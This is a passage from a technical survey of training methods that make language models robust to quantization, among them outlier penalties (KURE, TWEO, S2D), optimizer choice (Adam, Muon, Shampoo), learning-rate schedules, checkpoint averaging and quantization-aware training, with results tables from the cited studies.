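A publicly released chat model needs robustness to an unknown quantizer because its developer can't know whether users will run a 3-bit GGUF file or a 4-bit AWQ one. KURE also acts on weights, and most of these files quantize only weights. But Shkolnik and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

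Results on language models are less encouraging. Zanetti (2021), in *Quantization Aware Training, ERNIE and Kurtosis Regularizer*, tried KURE while fine-tuning ERNIE, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. One feed-forward matrix in each of its 12 blocks had a kurtosis orders of magnitude higher than that of the other matrices, which made the penalty so large that training stalled. Excluding those 12 matrices from the penalty allowed training to proceed, and the accuracy of the 8-bit model rose from 78.6% with QAT alone to 79.8% with QAT and KURE. The gain is small, comes from a single comparison, and required exempting the matrices with the worst outliers.

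Because kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, KURE can also leave the weights with a wide range. *R2 Loss* (2023) penalizes the range itself, and reports that models trained with KURE had wider weight ranges, and therefore larger quantization steps, than models trained with its range penalty.

### Penalizing outputs while rounding inputs

In *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tried penalizing either the kurtosis of the weights or the largest weight while pretraining language models. Training became unstable unless the penalty was too weak to have any effect. They had more success with a method that acts on both the inputs and outputs of each layer.

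For each layer's inputs, they used quantization-aware training (QAT) with learned clipping. Each layer has a lower and an upper limit, initially −4 and 4. The forward pass clips the input to this range and rounds it to 4 bits. In the backward pass, the gradient for a value outside the range goes to the limit it crossed instead of to the activation. Training can then adjust the limits to balance clipping against coarser rounding.

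Clipping activations makes them easier to round, but it can make the weights harder to round. Suppose a layer needs a contribution of 2 from one input coordinate, and ordinary training would produce it with an activation of 20 and a weight of 0.1. If the layer clips its inputs at 4, the weight has to grow to 0.5. The larger weight can increase the rounding step for every weight that shares that step. Nrusimha and colleagues describe this as the model "migrating" the difficulty from activations to weights.

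The second part of the method discourages this migration indirectly, by adding the kurtosis of each layer's output, multiplied by 0.00001, to the loss. Large weights on one input coordinate tend to produce outliers in the layer's output, which raise its kurtosis.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web text. In the table, the two models trained with QAT have 4-bit activations in every column, and the others have 16-bit activations only in the first.

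| Training | 16-bit weights | W4A4 with GPTQ | W4A4 with plain rounding | W3A4 with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.57 | 113,233 | 11,855 | 11,755 |
| Clipped inputs without rounding | 23.73 | 378 | 423 | 568 |
| Output penalty only | 23.72 | 8,720 | 8,140 | 10,235 |
| QAT on inputs only | 24.30 | 25.32 | 27.76 | 32.56 |
| QAT and output penalty | 24.10 | 24.57 | 24.90 | 26.83 |

The combined method's W4A4 perplexity of 24.57 is about 4% above the standard model's 16-bit result. QAT accounts for most of the improvement. The output penalty alone did little for 4-bit activations, but it made the QAT model's weights easier to round. Its benefit grew as weight precision fell. The penalty helped less at 300 million parameters.

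The standard model's perplexities are enormous partly because its activations were rounded with a simple method. OmniQuant, a more sophisticated post-training method, gave a W4A4 perplexity of 74.99, which is still poor.

The combined method has to start early because outlier channels appeared early in pretraining, both in the researchers' own models and in two public 7-billion-parameter models, Pythia and OLMo. When the researchers instead applied QAT to a finished 300-million-parameter model for another billion tokens, its W4A4 perplexity remained 16% above that of the 16-bit original. QAT also slowed training by about a tenth, even with custom GPU code.

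In this experiment, the output penalty did not help when only the weights were quantized. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the standard model had a perplexity of 24.10, while the model trained with only the output penalty had 24.57. Rounding also raised the penalized model's perplexity more (by 0.85 points, compared with 0.53).

### TWEO and the hidden state

The most dramatic reductions in outliers come from a penalty on the hidden state itself. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *TWEO*, whose title is short for "Transformers Without Extreme Outliers", add this term to the loss:

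R = average over all block outputs of (|a| / τ)^4

Here a is one coordinate of a block's output, and τ is a target scale, usually 3. They set λ to 0.01. Unlike kurtosis, this penalty depends on absolute size. With τ at 3, a value of 1.5 contributes 0.06 to the average, a value of 3 contributes 1, and a value of 30 contributes 10,000.

Because the penalty is averaged, a single moderate outlier adds little to the loss. In a model with 48 blocks and 1,600 coordinates, the dimensions of GPT-2 XL, processing 1,024 tokens, a single value of 30 in one block adds about 0.000001 to the total loss. A value of 3,000 adds about 127, far more than the usual prediction loss of around 2.5. The model can therefore keep moderate outliers but not massive activations.

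Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. With the penalty, the largest activation seen during training stayed at or below 20 at every size. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty lowered it from 32,889 to 19. In Swin-T, an image model, the penalty lowered the largest activation from 1,556 to 22, while gated attention lowered it only to 976.

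The penalty was designed mainly for training in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The version used for activations can't represent numbers above 448, so larger values have to be scaled down, and the other values that share their scaling factor become less precise. With one factor per tensor, standard FP8 training of GPT-2 XL failed, ending at a perplexity of 93.28. With the penalty, it reached 12.58, close to the 12.39 it reached with the penalty at 16 bits. According to the supplement to *TWEO*, the penalty alone added 1% to 2% to training time. With the penalty, FP8 training was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training, by 21% at 1.5 billion parameters and 36% at 7 billion.

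The penalty also made finished models much easier to quantize to 8 bits. This table gives perplexity for models trained at 16 bits.

| Model | Training | Before rounding | W8A8, one step per tensor | W8A8, one activation step per token | 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | Standard | 20.04 | 86.60 | 22.02 | 20.32 |
| 124M | TWEO | 18.83 | 20.82 | 19.51 | 19.11 |
| 1.5B | Standard | 13.84 | 1,873 | 22.01 | 14.08 |
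| 1.5B | TWEO | 12.39 | 13.09 | 12.66 | 12.58 |
| 7B | Standard | 12.49 | 5,463 | 386 | 12.67 |
| 7B | TWEO | 12.02 | 12.93 | 12.18 | 12.01 |

The benefit is largest when a whole tensor shares one quantization step size, the fastest scheme and the most sensitive to outliers. It nearly disappears when only the weights are quantized, as in the experiments by Nrusimha and colleagues. SmoothQuant also brought the standard 1.5-billion-parameter model to 14.01 at W8A8, as long as the hidden state passed between blocks stayed at 16 bits. TWEO's practical advantage is that this state can be quantized too.

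The penalized models were better even before rounding, which is surprising because the penalty restricts the model. Two of the standard 16-bit runs, at 350 and 774 million parameters, collapsed during training, so the baselines may have been unusually unstable.

Liang and colleagues argue that outliers come from the trained weights and don't depend on the meaning of the input. When they fed random tokens to Qwen2.5-0.5B, its largest activation averaged 1,622, compared with 1,690 for real text. The largest activation in an untrained copy stayed below 10. The result doesn't rule out the attention-sink explanation, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly any first token, even a random one, triggers a massive activation.

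### What a penalty can miss

Lowering the maximum activation doesn't guarantee a better quantized model. The supplement to *TWEO* tests a version of the penalty that uses squares instead of fourth powers, which reduced the maximum in the smallest GPT-2 from 823 to 158. But with 8-bit activations and one step size per tensor, perplexity was worse with this penalty (137.62) than with none (82.94). As noted earlier, lowering kurtosis doesn't guarantee a better quantized model either.

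Even without extreme values, a coarse grid still limits accuracy. With both weights and activations at 6 bits, Swin-T's accuracy was 0.19% with standard training and 51.69% with TWEO, still far below its original 81.40%. Liang and colleagues left 4-bit experiments for future work.

Another gap is that the penalties don't cover every tensor that gets quantized. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use SwiGLU, a feed-forward design that multiplies two projections of its input. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) penalizes large hidden states and shows algebraically that this limits the inputs of layers that read the hidden state directly. The penalty does not usefully limit the product inside the feed-forward block, which can still have heavy tails and which W4A4 also rounds. For the layers that the penalty does protect, random Hadamard rotations after training worked almost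 as well. TWEO's penalty also applies only to block outputs, and its language models followed the older GPT-2 design, so its results may not carry over fully to SwiGLU models.

One way to avoid moving the problem elsewhere is to penalize the part of a weight matrix that creates the outliers. *S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) penalizes singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches inputs along particular directions. The penalty is proportional to the sum of σ^(n+1) over singular values σ, with n greater than 1. Setting n to 1 would give ordinary weight decay, and higher values concentrate the penalty on the largest σ. *S2D* applies the penalty only to layers where a few singular values account for most of the largest activation.

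This penalty works during fine-tuning, so it doesn't require pretraining a new model. It improved W4A4 accuracy on ImageNet by up to 7%, and by 4% when combined with QAT. The experiments covered vision and vision-language models, so the penalty's effect on a text-only chat model is unknown.

### Outcomes measured

None of the experiments described here tested refusal. The image studies mainly measured classification accuracy, and Zanetti measured accuracy on a language classification task. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity for their language models. Nrusimha and colleagues added three multiple-choice tests, but ran them on a model with 16-bit weights rather than the final W4A4 model.

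The newly pretrained language models also had no safety training, so they had no learned refusals for quantization to damage. If developers later safety-trained these models without the penalty, they would need to check that the outliers had not returned.

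## How the optimizer and training schedule affect quantization

Developers can also make a model easier to quantize by changing the optimizer or the training schedule, without changing the architecture or the loss. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, affects how outliers form. The training schedule, which sets the size of those changes over time, affects how much harm a given rounding error does. Studies conflict on which optimizer is best for quantization, but their findings on schedules are more consistent. Most of the schedule studies quantize only the weights, as is usual for the model files that people download.

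### Why Adam favors particular channels

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. It changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients steps about as large as those of weights with big gradients.

Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so the length of its steps depends on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step has length η, the learning rate. If the same gradient is turned by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), Adam moves both weights by η, and the step is 41% longer. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of the same length in both cases.

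Apart from the optimizer, little in a transformer favors the axes of the hidden state, each of which is one channel. This is why QuaRot can rotate the hidden state without changing the output. If training treated all directions alike, a feature that needed a large activation could point in any direction, and most directions would spread it over thousands of channels. An optimizer that favors the axes can align the feature with a single channel, which then becomes an outlier channel. Park and colleagues take this account from earlier work and add that normalization layers with a separate learned scale for each channel also favor the axes.

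This explains why large values end up in single channels, but not why they become large. Attention and normalization may matter more for that.

### Muon's orthogonalized update

Muon keeps a running average G of each weight matrix's gradient and splits it into G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ holds the singular values. It discards Σ and updates the weights with UVᵀ, so the update is equally strong in every direction.

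Muon's update, UVᵀ, has no preferred axes. Rotating the hidden state by an orthogonal matrix Q turns G into QG and the update into QUVᵀ, which is the original update rotated the same way.

Computing singular values at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeating

X → aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

a few times. Because XXᵀX = UΣ³Vᵀ, each round leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. Suitable constants bring all the singular values close to 1.

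In tests by Park and colleagues, Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and needed a third less memory, because it doesn't store v. Shampoo, a related optimizer, ran at 75.5% of Adam's speed and needed about three times Adam's memory. Shampoo stores one matrix that summarizes past gradients across rows and another across columns, and uses both to rescale each new gradient. If these matrices summarized only the current gradient, Shampoo's update would also be UVᵀ.

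### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Outlier-Safe Pre-Training is Park and colleagues' method for preventing outliers, and it has three parts:

- **Muon** replaces Adam for all weights except the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Using Muon there too would slow training by another 6%.
- **Single-Scale RMSNorm** computes γ · x / ‖x‖ with one learned number γ, so normalization can't enlarge one channel relative to the others. Fixing γ in advance made training slow at first or unstable later.
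- **The embedding projection** is a learned square matrix after the input embedding, with another before the output embedding. Adam can still create outliers in the embeddings, and these matrices spread them over many channels. Developers can multiply the matrices into the embeddings after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

Park and colleagues tested the parts on models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives perplexity after plain rounding. In the last column, a Hadamard rotation also spreads out the activations inside the feed-forward blocks.

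| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16-bit | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | W4A4 | W4A4 with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 21.6 | about 100,000 | about 30,000 |
| Muon alone | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 934.3 | 15.7 |
| All three parts | 0.04 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |

Muon alone lowered kurtosis by only 13%, yet it greatly reduced the damage from rounding. Adding one of the other two parts gave a kurtosis of 66.69 and a W4A4 perplexity of 43.3, while adding the other instead gave 703.23 and 99.7. Only the full combination kept kurtosis near zero throughout training. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore cautions against crediting the whole improvement to the optimizer.

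Among these models, lower kurtosis did not always mean lower perplexity after quantization. When the embeddings were also trained with Muon, kurtosis was 361.35, far below that of Muon alone, but W4A4 perplexity was about 1,000,000. With the feed-forward rotation, Muon alone had a perplexity of 15.7, while the two versions with one added part had perplexities of 33.7 and 22.1 despite their lower kurtosis.

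Park and colleagues then trained an Adam model and an Outlier-Safe model on a trillion tokens each. At 4 bits, the Outlier-Safe model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks and the Adam model 26.5. Twelve public models of similar size scored between 26.2 and 29.3. Many of the tests are multiple-choice, and the Adam model's scores on several were close to chance. Before quantization, the Adam model was slightly better, at 45.9 to the Outlier-Safe model's 44.4.

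W4A4 rounding still badly damaged the Outlier-Safe model's performance on tasks that require writing an answer. Its score fell from 10.5 to 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 22.4 to 7.8 on TriviaQA, a trivia test. A chat model's refusals are also written answers, so the average may overstate how well its behavior would survive the rounding.

Better post-training quantization methods remove most of the Outlier-Safe model's advantage. This table gives perplexity at 4 bits. SpinQuant is similar to QuaRot but learns its rotations.

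| Quantization method | Adam | Outlier-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Feed-forward rotation | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

The Adam model's perplexity is 16% higher with QuaRot and 9% higher with SpinQuant. Someone who already has an Adam-trained model can therefore use rotation to get most of the benefit without pretraining a new one. The Outlier-Safe model does about as well with GPTQ as with QuaRot, so it may not need rotation.

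### Six optimizers at equal loss

Vlassis and colleagues compared six optimizers and found nearly the opposite result for Muon. They chose each optimizer's learning rate by testing several values. They compared models at equal loss, so an optimizer is unlikely to have looked robust merely because its model had learned less.

They then used plain rounding to quantize the weights and activations to 4 bits (W4A4), with one step size per row. The table gives average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 33%.

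| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 40.23% | 41.88% | 40.84% |
| 125 million | 45.15% | 45.23% | 45.68% |
| 350 million | 49.23% | 47.42% | 53.93% |
| 500 million | 55.17% | 50.60% | 55.65% |
| 760 million | 59.22% | 50.00% | 59.26% |
| 1.5 billion | 62.51% | 47.75% | 63.88% |

AdamW is a common version of Adam with a different form of weight decay. Muon did slightly better than AdamW in the two smallest models but much worse as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, Muon's test loss after quantization was 9.725 (a perplexity of roughly 17,000), compared with 3.769 (roughly 43) for AdamW and 3.639 (roughly 38) for Shampoo.

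Outlier size would have predicted the reverse. Muon's models had the lowest MMR and Shampoo's had the highest.

Shampoo's advantage over AdamW is less certain than Muon's disadvantage. At 500 million parameters, Shampoo had the best accuracy of the six optimizers but the worst test loss. It also took 27% longer per training step than AdamW at 1.5 billion parameters.

The choice of optimizer mattered much less when Vlassis and colleagues used quantization-aware training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the 4-bit models trained this way scored 66.82% with AdamW, 67.08% with Muon and 67.34% with Shampoo.

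### How error grows from layer to layer

To explain why the outlier measures failed, Vlassis and colleagues split each layer's error into a part from earlier layers and a part the layer itself adds.

Suppose a layer computes f(x) in the original model. In the quantized model, the layer has become f′ and its input has become x′. The total change in its output is

f′(x′) − f(x)

This change has two causes, the changed input and the changed layer. The effect of changing one depends on whether the other has already changed, so Vlassis and colleagues average over both orders:

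inherited error: a = ½[(f′(x′) − f′(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x))]

new error: b = ½[(f′(x′) − f(x′)) + (f′(x) − f(x))]

Adding the two lines cancels everything except f′(x′) − f(x), so a + b is exactly the total change. The squared length of a + b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b. Dividing by ‖f(x)‖² gives the relative squared error

R = A + B + C

where A = ‖a‖² / ‖f(x)‖² is the inherited term, B = ‖b‖² / ‖f(x)‖² is the new term, and C = 2a·b / ‖f(x)‖² is the interaction between them. C is positive when the two errors point in similar directions and negative when they partly cancel.

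For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, and rounding changes the 2 to 2.1. Earlier rounding has also changed the input from 10 to 11, so the output rises from 20 to 23.1. Under the formulas, 2.05 of the 3.1 error comes from the changed input and 1.05 from the changed layer. R is about 0.024, made up of 0.0105 inherited, 0.0028 new and 0.0108 from the interaction.

The gain of a layer, G, is its inherited term A divided by the previous layer's R. In the example, the previous R was (1/10)² = 0.01, so the gain is about 1.05. Across layers,

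R_ℓ = G_ℓ · R_(ℓ−1) + B_ℓ + C_ℓ

Outliers mainly affect B, the new error a layer adds, because they make that layer's rounding coarser. Gain is the factor by which a layer scales the error it receives, and gains multiply across layers. If each of 50 layers adds the same B, and we ignore the interaction between new and inherited error, the final error is 50B with a gain of 1 in every layer, about 1,164B with a gain of 1.1, and about 10B with a gain of 0.9. Halving B in every layer would only halve these totals, so a model with few outliers and a high gain can have a larger final error than one with many outliers and a low gain.

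The measurements on the 760-million-parameter models fit this explanation. The inherited term made up most of the error in nearly every layer. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gain, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest.

In a linear layer, the gain compares how much the weights stretch the incoming error with how much they stretch the activations. Rounding barely changed the maximum amount the weights could stretch any vector, so the differences in gain came almost entirely from the directions of the error and activations. With AdamW and Shampoo, the error pointed more toward directions that the weights stretch less. Muon's updates have equal strength in every direction, which may produce weights that stretch all directions more evenly and so shrink the error less. Vlassis and colleagues did not test that explanation.

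The error R at the last layer correlated strongly with accuracy after quantization. Its practical use is limited because calculating it requires running the quantized model alongside the original, and a developer who can run the quantized model can test its accuracy directly.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies don't conflict over Outlier-Safe Pre-Training as a whole, because Vlassis and colleagues tested neither its normalization nor its embedding projection. They do conflict over Muon alone, which quantized better than Adam in one study and much worse in the other. Their setups differ in several ways:

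| | Park and colleagues | Vlassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | LLaMA | OLMo2 with squared ReLU |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 70 or 700 | 20 |
| Models compared at | Equal tokens | Equal loss |
| Learning rate | 0.005 for Adam, 0.0005 for Muon | Best of several for each optimizer |
| Rounding | Nearest value, with a zero point | Nearest value, symmetric, one step per row |

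Quantizer details probably don't explain why the two studies conflict, since both used plain rounding. The more important difference is that Park and colleagues' Adam model dropped to near-chance accuracy at W4A4, while Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW model kept most of its accuracy.

OLMo2's architecture is a likely reason. It normalizes each block's output, as well as the queries and keys inside attention. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, normalization after each block greatly reduced the largest activation. Adam may therefore have produced much milder outliers than usual in the OLMo2 models, leaving less for Muon to improve.

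The feed-forward blocks may explain why Muon did so badly in Vlassis and colleagues' post-training tests. In Park and colleagues' Muon-only model, rotating the activations inside these blocks lowered perplexity from 934.3 to 15.7, which means that much of the model's remaining error arose in these blocks. Vlassis and colleagues applied no rotation in their post-training tests, and their feed-forward blocks used a squared activation function, which makes large values even larger. Muon performed well in their quantization-aware training, which did include a rotation, but those models could also adapt to rounding.

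Learning rates may also have contributed. Vlassis and colleagues found that higher rates increased the MMR with every optimizer, and Park and colleagues used a rate ten times as high for Adam as for Muon. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because learning rates aren't directly comparable between optimizers.

Neither study supports choosing Muon by itself to make a model easier to quantize. Training both architectures with both optimizers, with and without the other Outlier-Safe parts, would show how much each choice affects quantization.

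### Learning rate and curvature

Most training runs end by lowering the learning rate, which improves the unquantized model. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that this step also makes a model more sensitive to quantization. They used GPTQ to quantize the weights of hundreds of checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits. The checkpoints came from six public training efforts, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

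SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens before the rate was lowered. The damage from quantization rose early in training, stayed nearly flat for most of the constant phase, and increased sharply once the rate began to fall. In the OLMo2 models, the damage grew slowly while the learning rate fell slowly, then quickly during a short, steep drop at the end.

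The researchers also trained their own 160-million-parameter models, changing one setting at a time. Higher peak learning rates consistently led to less damage from quantization. Peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar loss at full precision, but the model trained at 0.003 was better after quantization. Stronger weight decay also reduced the damage, but by less.

The likely reason is curvature, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Let Δ be the vector of rounding errors in all the weights. Near the end of training the gradient is small, so quantization raises the loss by approximately

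½ · ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the rounding errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the average increase is ½ · s² · Tr(H). The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along all the coordinate axes.

A high learning rate keeps training away from sharply curved regions. On a one-dimensional loss of ½λx², a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. If the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Lowering the learning rate tenfold raises this limit tenfold. Modern optimizers behave in more complicated ways, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that both the trace and the largest curvature rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

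The paper also reports that quantization moved the weights farther in models trained at higher learning rates, yet those models lost less performance. The larger rounding error did less harm because the loss was flatter around those weights. This is direct evidence against using the size of the rounding error to predict how much a model will change.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reduced curvature deliberately. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions where nearby weights also give low loss, but it roughly doubles the computation per step.

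In 60-million-parameter models trained on 24 billion tokens, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) cut the loss increase caused by 4-bit quantization from 0.14 to 0.08. With much longer training, it cut the increase by a factor of two to three. Higher peak learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay also helped, even when they made the unquantized model worse. A peak rate of 0.003 led to the least quantization damage among the rates tested, although it was ten times the best rate for the unquantized model.

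SAM adds little compute overall if developers use it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a public 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, either with SAM or in the usual way. The SAM model scored slightly lower on benchmarks before quantization (42.9 versus 43.2) but lost 40% less performance when quantized to 4 bits. For three of four fine-tuning datasets, it also kept more of its earlier abilities.

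### Averaging checkpoints

Averaging the weights from several points in training can replace much of the final learning-rate decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and averaged its recent checkpoints. The averaged model was worse than models trained with learning-rate decay at full precision, but better than all of them at 3 bits. Among the OLMo2 models, averages of several final training runs also quantized better than any of the individual runs.

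*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains weight averaging as a tradeoff between lag and noise. Each checkpoint contains real progress plus random variation from the order of the training data. Averaging cancels some of this variation but also includes older checkpoints that have made less progress.

If w_d is the weight given to the checkpoint that is d checkpoints old, the average age is Σ d · w_d. When the noise in different checkpoints is independent, the share of its variance that remains is Σ w_d². For ten checkpoints, these formulas give:

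| Averaging method | Average age | Noise variance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 100% |
| Linearly more weight on recent ones | 3 | 12.7% |
| Equal weights | 4.5 | 10% |

The best weight to put on recent checkpoints depends on the number of bits. In Wang and colleagues' model of GPTQ, quantization error is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)², where b is the number of bits. The error is therefore 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4, which makes removing noise more valuable at 2 bits. This is consistent with experiments on language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, where more weight on recent checkpoints tended to help at 4 bits and hurt at 2 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ.

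At 1.3 billion parameters, the averaging method gave lower mean perplexity across 2, 3 and 4 bits than either of two schedules with a falling learning rate. The improvement was largest at 2 bits. In the 125-million-parameter model, averaging raised perplexity only slightly before quantization (31.79, compared with 31.31 for the better schedule) and lowered the trace of the Hessian by 25%.

The theory covers a much simpler version of GPTQ, with random rounding and one scale for the whole model. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was also trained on only 20 billion tokens, far fewer than is typical for a commercial model of that size.

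### Training length

Longer training may itself make models harder to quantize. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and quantized their weights with GPTQ. The increase in loss followed

δ = C · (D^α / N^β) · e^(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Because α and β were similar, the damage depended mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplied it by a constant factor.

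The formula implies that extra training can eventually make a quantized model worse, because the original model improves more and more slowly with more data while the damage from quantization keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues observed this in their smallest models at low precision. They note that Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, roughly twice the highest ratio in their experiments.

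*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar trend in checkpoints of the public Pythia models, with damage proportional to D^0.53. At that rate, ten times as much training would multiply the damage by 3.4.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that these studies mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. Kumar and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, so changing a run's length also changed its schedule. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment with that schedule, quantization damage again grew with training length. When they instead held the rate constant before lowering it, the damage grew more slowly at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million.

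Their results don't rule out that training length has a separate effect. The 160-million-parameter models were trained on at most about 625 tokens per parameter. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on up to 3,200, and quantization did much more damage at the highest ratios, including when the learning rate was held constant and then lowered. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that, in models trained with simulated rounding, quantization error at W4A4 also grows with the number of training tokens.

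Park and colleagues also saw a larger loss from quantization after longer training, even in a model without outliers. When they increased the training data from 100 billion to a trillion tokens, the Outlier-Safe model's benchmark average rose from 41.4 to 44.4 before quantization but fell from about 38 to 35.7 at 4 bits, although kurtosis remained low. The schedule seems to explain part of the earlier trend, but very long training probably also makes models somewhat more sensitive to quantization.

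### Fine-tuning after pretraining

Developers who start from a public model can't change how it was pretrained, but they can choose the optimizer for fine-tuning. There is no reliable evidence yet that this choice affects quantization. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026), in *Advancing Model Refinement*, originally reported that fine-tuning with Muon made models more robust to 4-bit GPTQ than fine-tuning with Adam. In a correction, they explain that the software had silently replaced both optimizers with AdamW, so the differences had nothing to do with Muon. They also found that repeated quantizations of the same model differed by up to several points on their benchmarks, enough for one optimizer to appear better by chance.

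Later training stages affect how well a model quantizes. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage of the training that turned it into an assistant. Training on long documents reduced the damage from quantization, and a stage focused on reasoning greatly increased it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teach a model how to respond to users, then lowered it again. The released model, a weighted average of the preference-trained model (90%) and an earlier checkpoint (10%), lost less from quantization than either.

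A developer could apply the same kind of averaging to a safety-trained model with almost no extra compute. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured text loss and benchmark accuracy, not refusal. Including a checkpoint from before safety training in the average could also weaken refusals even before quantization.

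## Training at low precision or for several precisions

The methods described so far prepare a model for rounding after training. Developers can also include rounding in the training itself, so that the optimizer can correct the resulting errors. Models trained this way can work at 2 bits or fewer, where rounding a finished model usually fails. Some of them also reach users in exactly the form the developer tested, which is unusual for a quantized chat model.

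### One step of quantization-aware training

QAT keeps two copies of each weight. The latent weight w is a high-precision number that the optimizer adjusts, and the rounded weight ŵ is the one the model computes with. A training step has four parts:

1. Round each latent weight to the grid: ŵ = s · round(w / s), where s is the quantization step.
2. Run the model with the rounded weights and calculate the loss L.
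3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each rounded weight, ∂L/∂ŵ.
4. Use that gradient to update the latent weight, as if there had been no rounding.

The last part is the straight-through estimator. By the chain rule, the exact gradient for the latent weight is ∂L/∂ŵ · ∂ŵ/∂w. But rounding is a step function, so ∂ŵ/∂w is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. With the exact gradient, the weights would never change. The straight-through estimator replaces ∂ŵ/∂w with 1.

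For example, suppose the grid has a step of 0.1 and a latent weight is 0.34, so the model uses 0.3. If each update adds 0.004, the latent weight reaches 0.352 after three updates and the model starts using 0.4. Without the latent copy, each update would turn 0.3 into 0.304, which rounds back to 0.3, so the weight would never change. The latent copy needs enough precision to record such small changes. *Spectra* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which storing it at 8 bits instead of 16 clearly hurt performance.

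The estimator can also leave latent weights close to a rounding boundary. If the best value for a weight is 0.33, the gradient pushes it up whenever the model uses 0.3 and down whenever the model uses 0.4. The latent weight then hovers around 0.35, and a slightly different grid could round it the other way. This may partly explain why the ResNet-18 classifier in the KURE experiments, trained for one 4-bit grid, failed when the step size changed by 2%.

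QAT's advantage over post-training methods depends heavily on the number of bits. *WinQ* (2026) compares the two on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, rounding only the weights. The table gives perplexity, which was 9.6 before quantization. ParetoQ is an existing QAT method, used here with 20 billion training tokens.

| Weight bits | Plain rounding | GPTQ | SpinQuant | QAT (ParetoQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
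| 4 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 68.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| 2 | about 1,500,000 | about 330 | 46.7 | 12.5 |

At 4 bits, SpinQuant's learned rotations matched QAT on perplexity, but QAT averaged 58.7% across eight question-answering tests, compared with 56.5% for SpinQuant. At 2 bits, only QAT produced a usable model.

### Ternary models trained from scratch

Native low-bit training applies the same procedure from the first step of pretraining. The best-known example is BitNet b1.58, from Microsoft Research, whose weights can take only three values. For each weight matrix W, the rounding rule is

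γ = mean of |W|

Ŵ = round(clip(W / γ, −1, 1))

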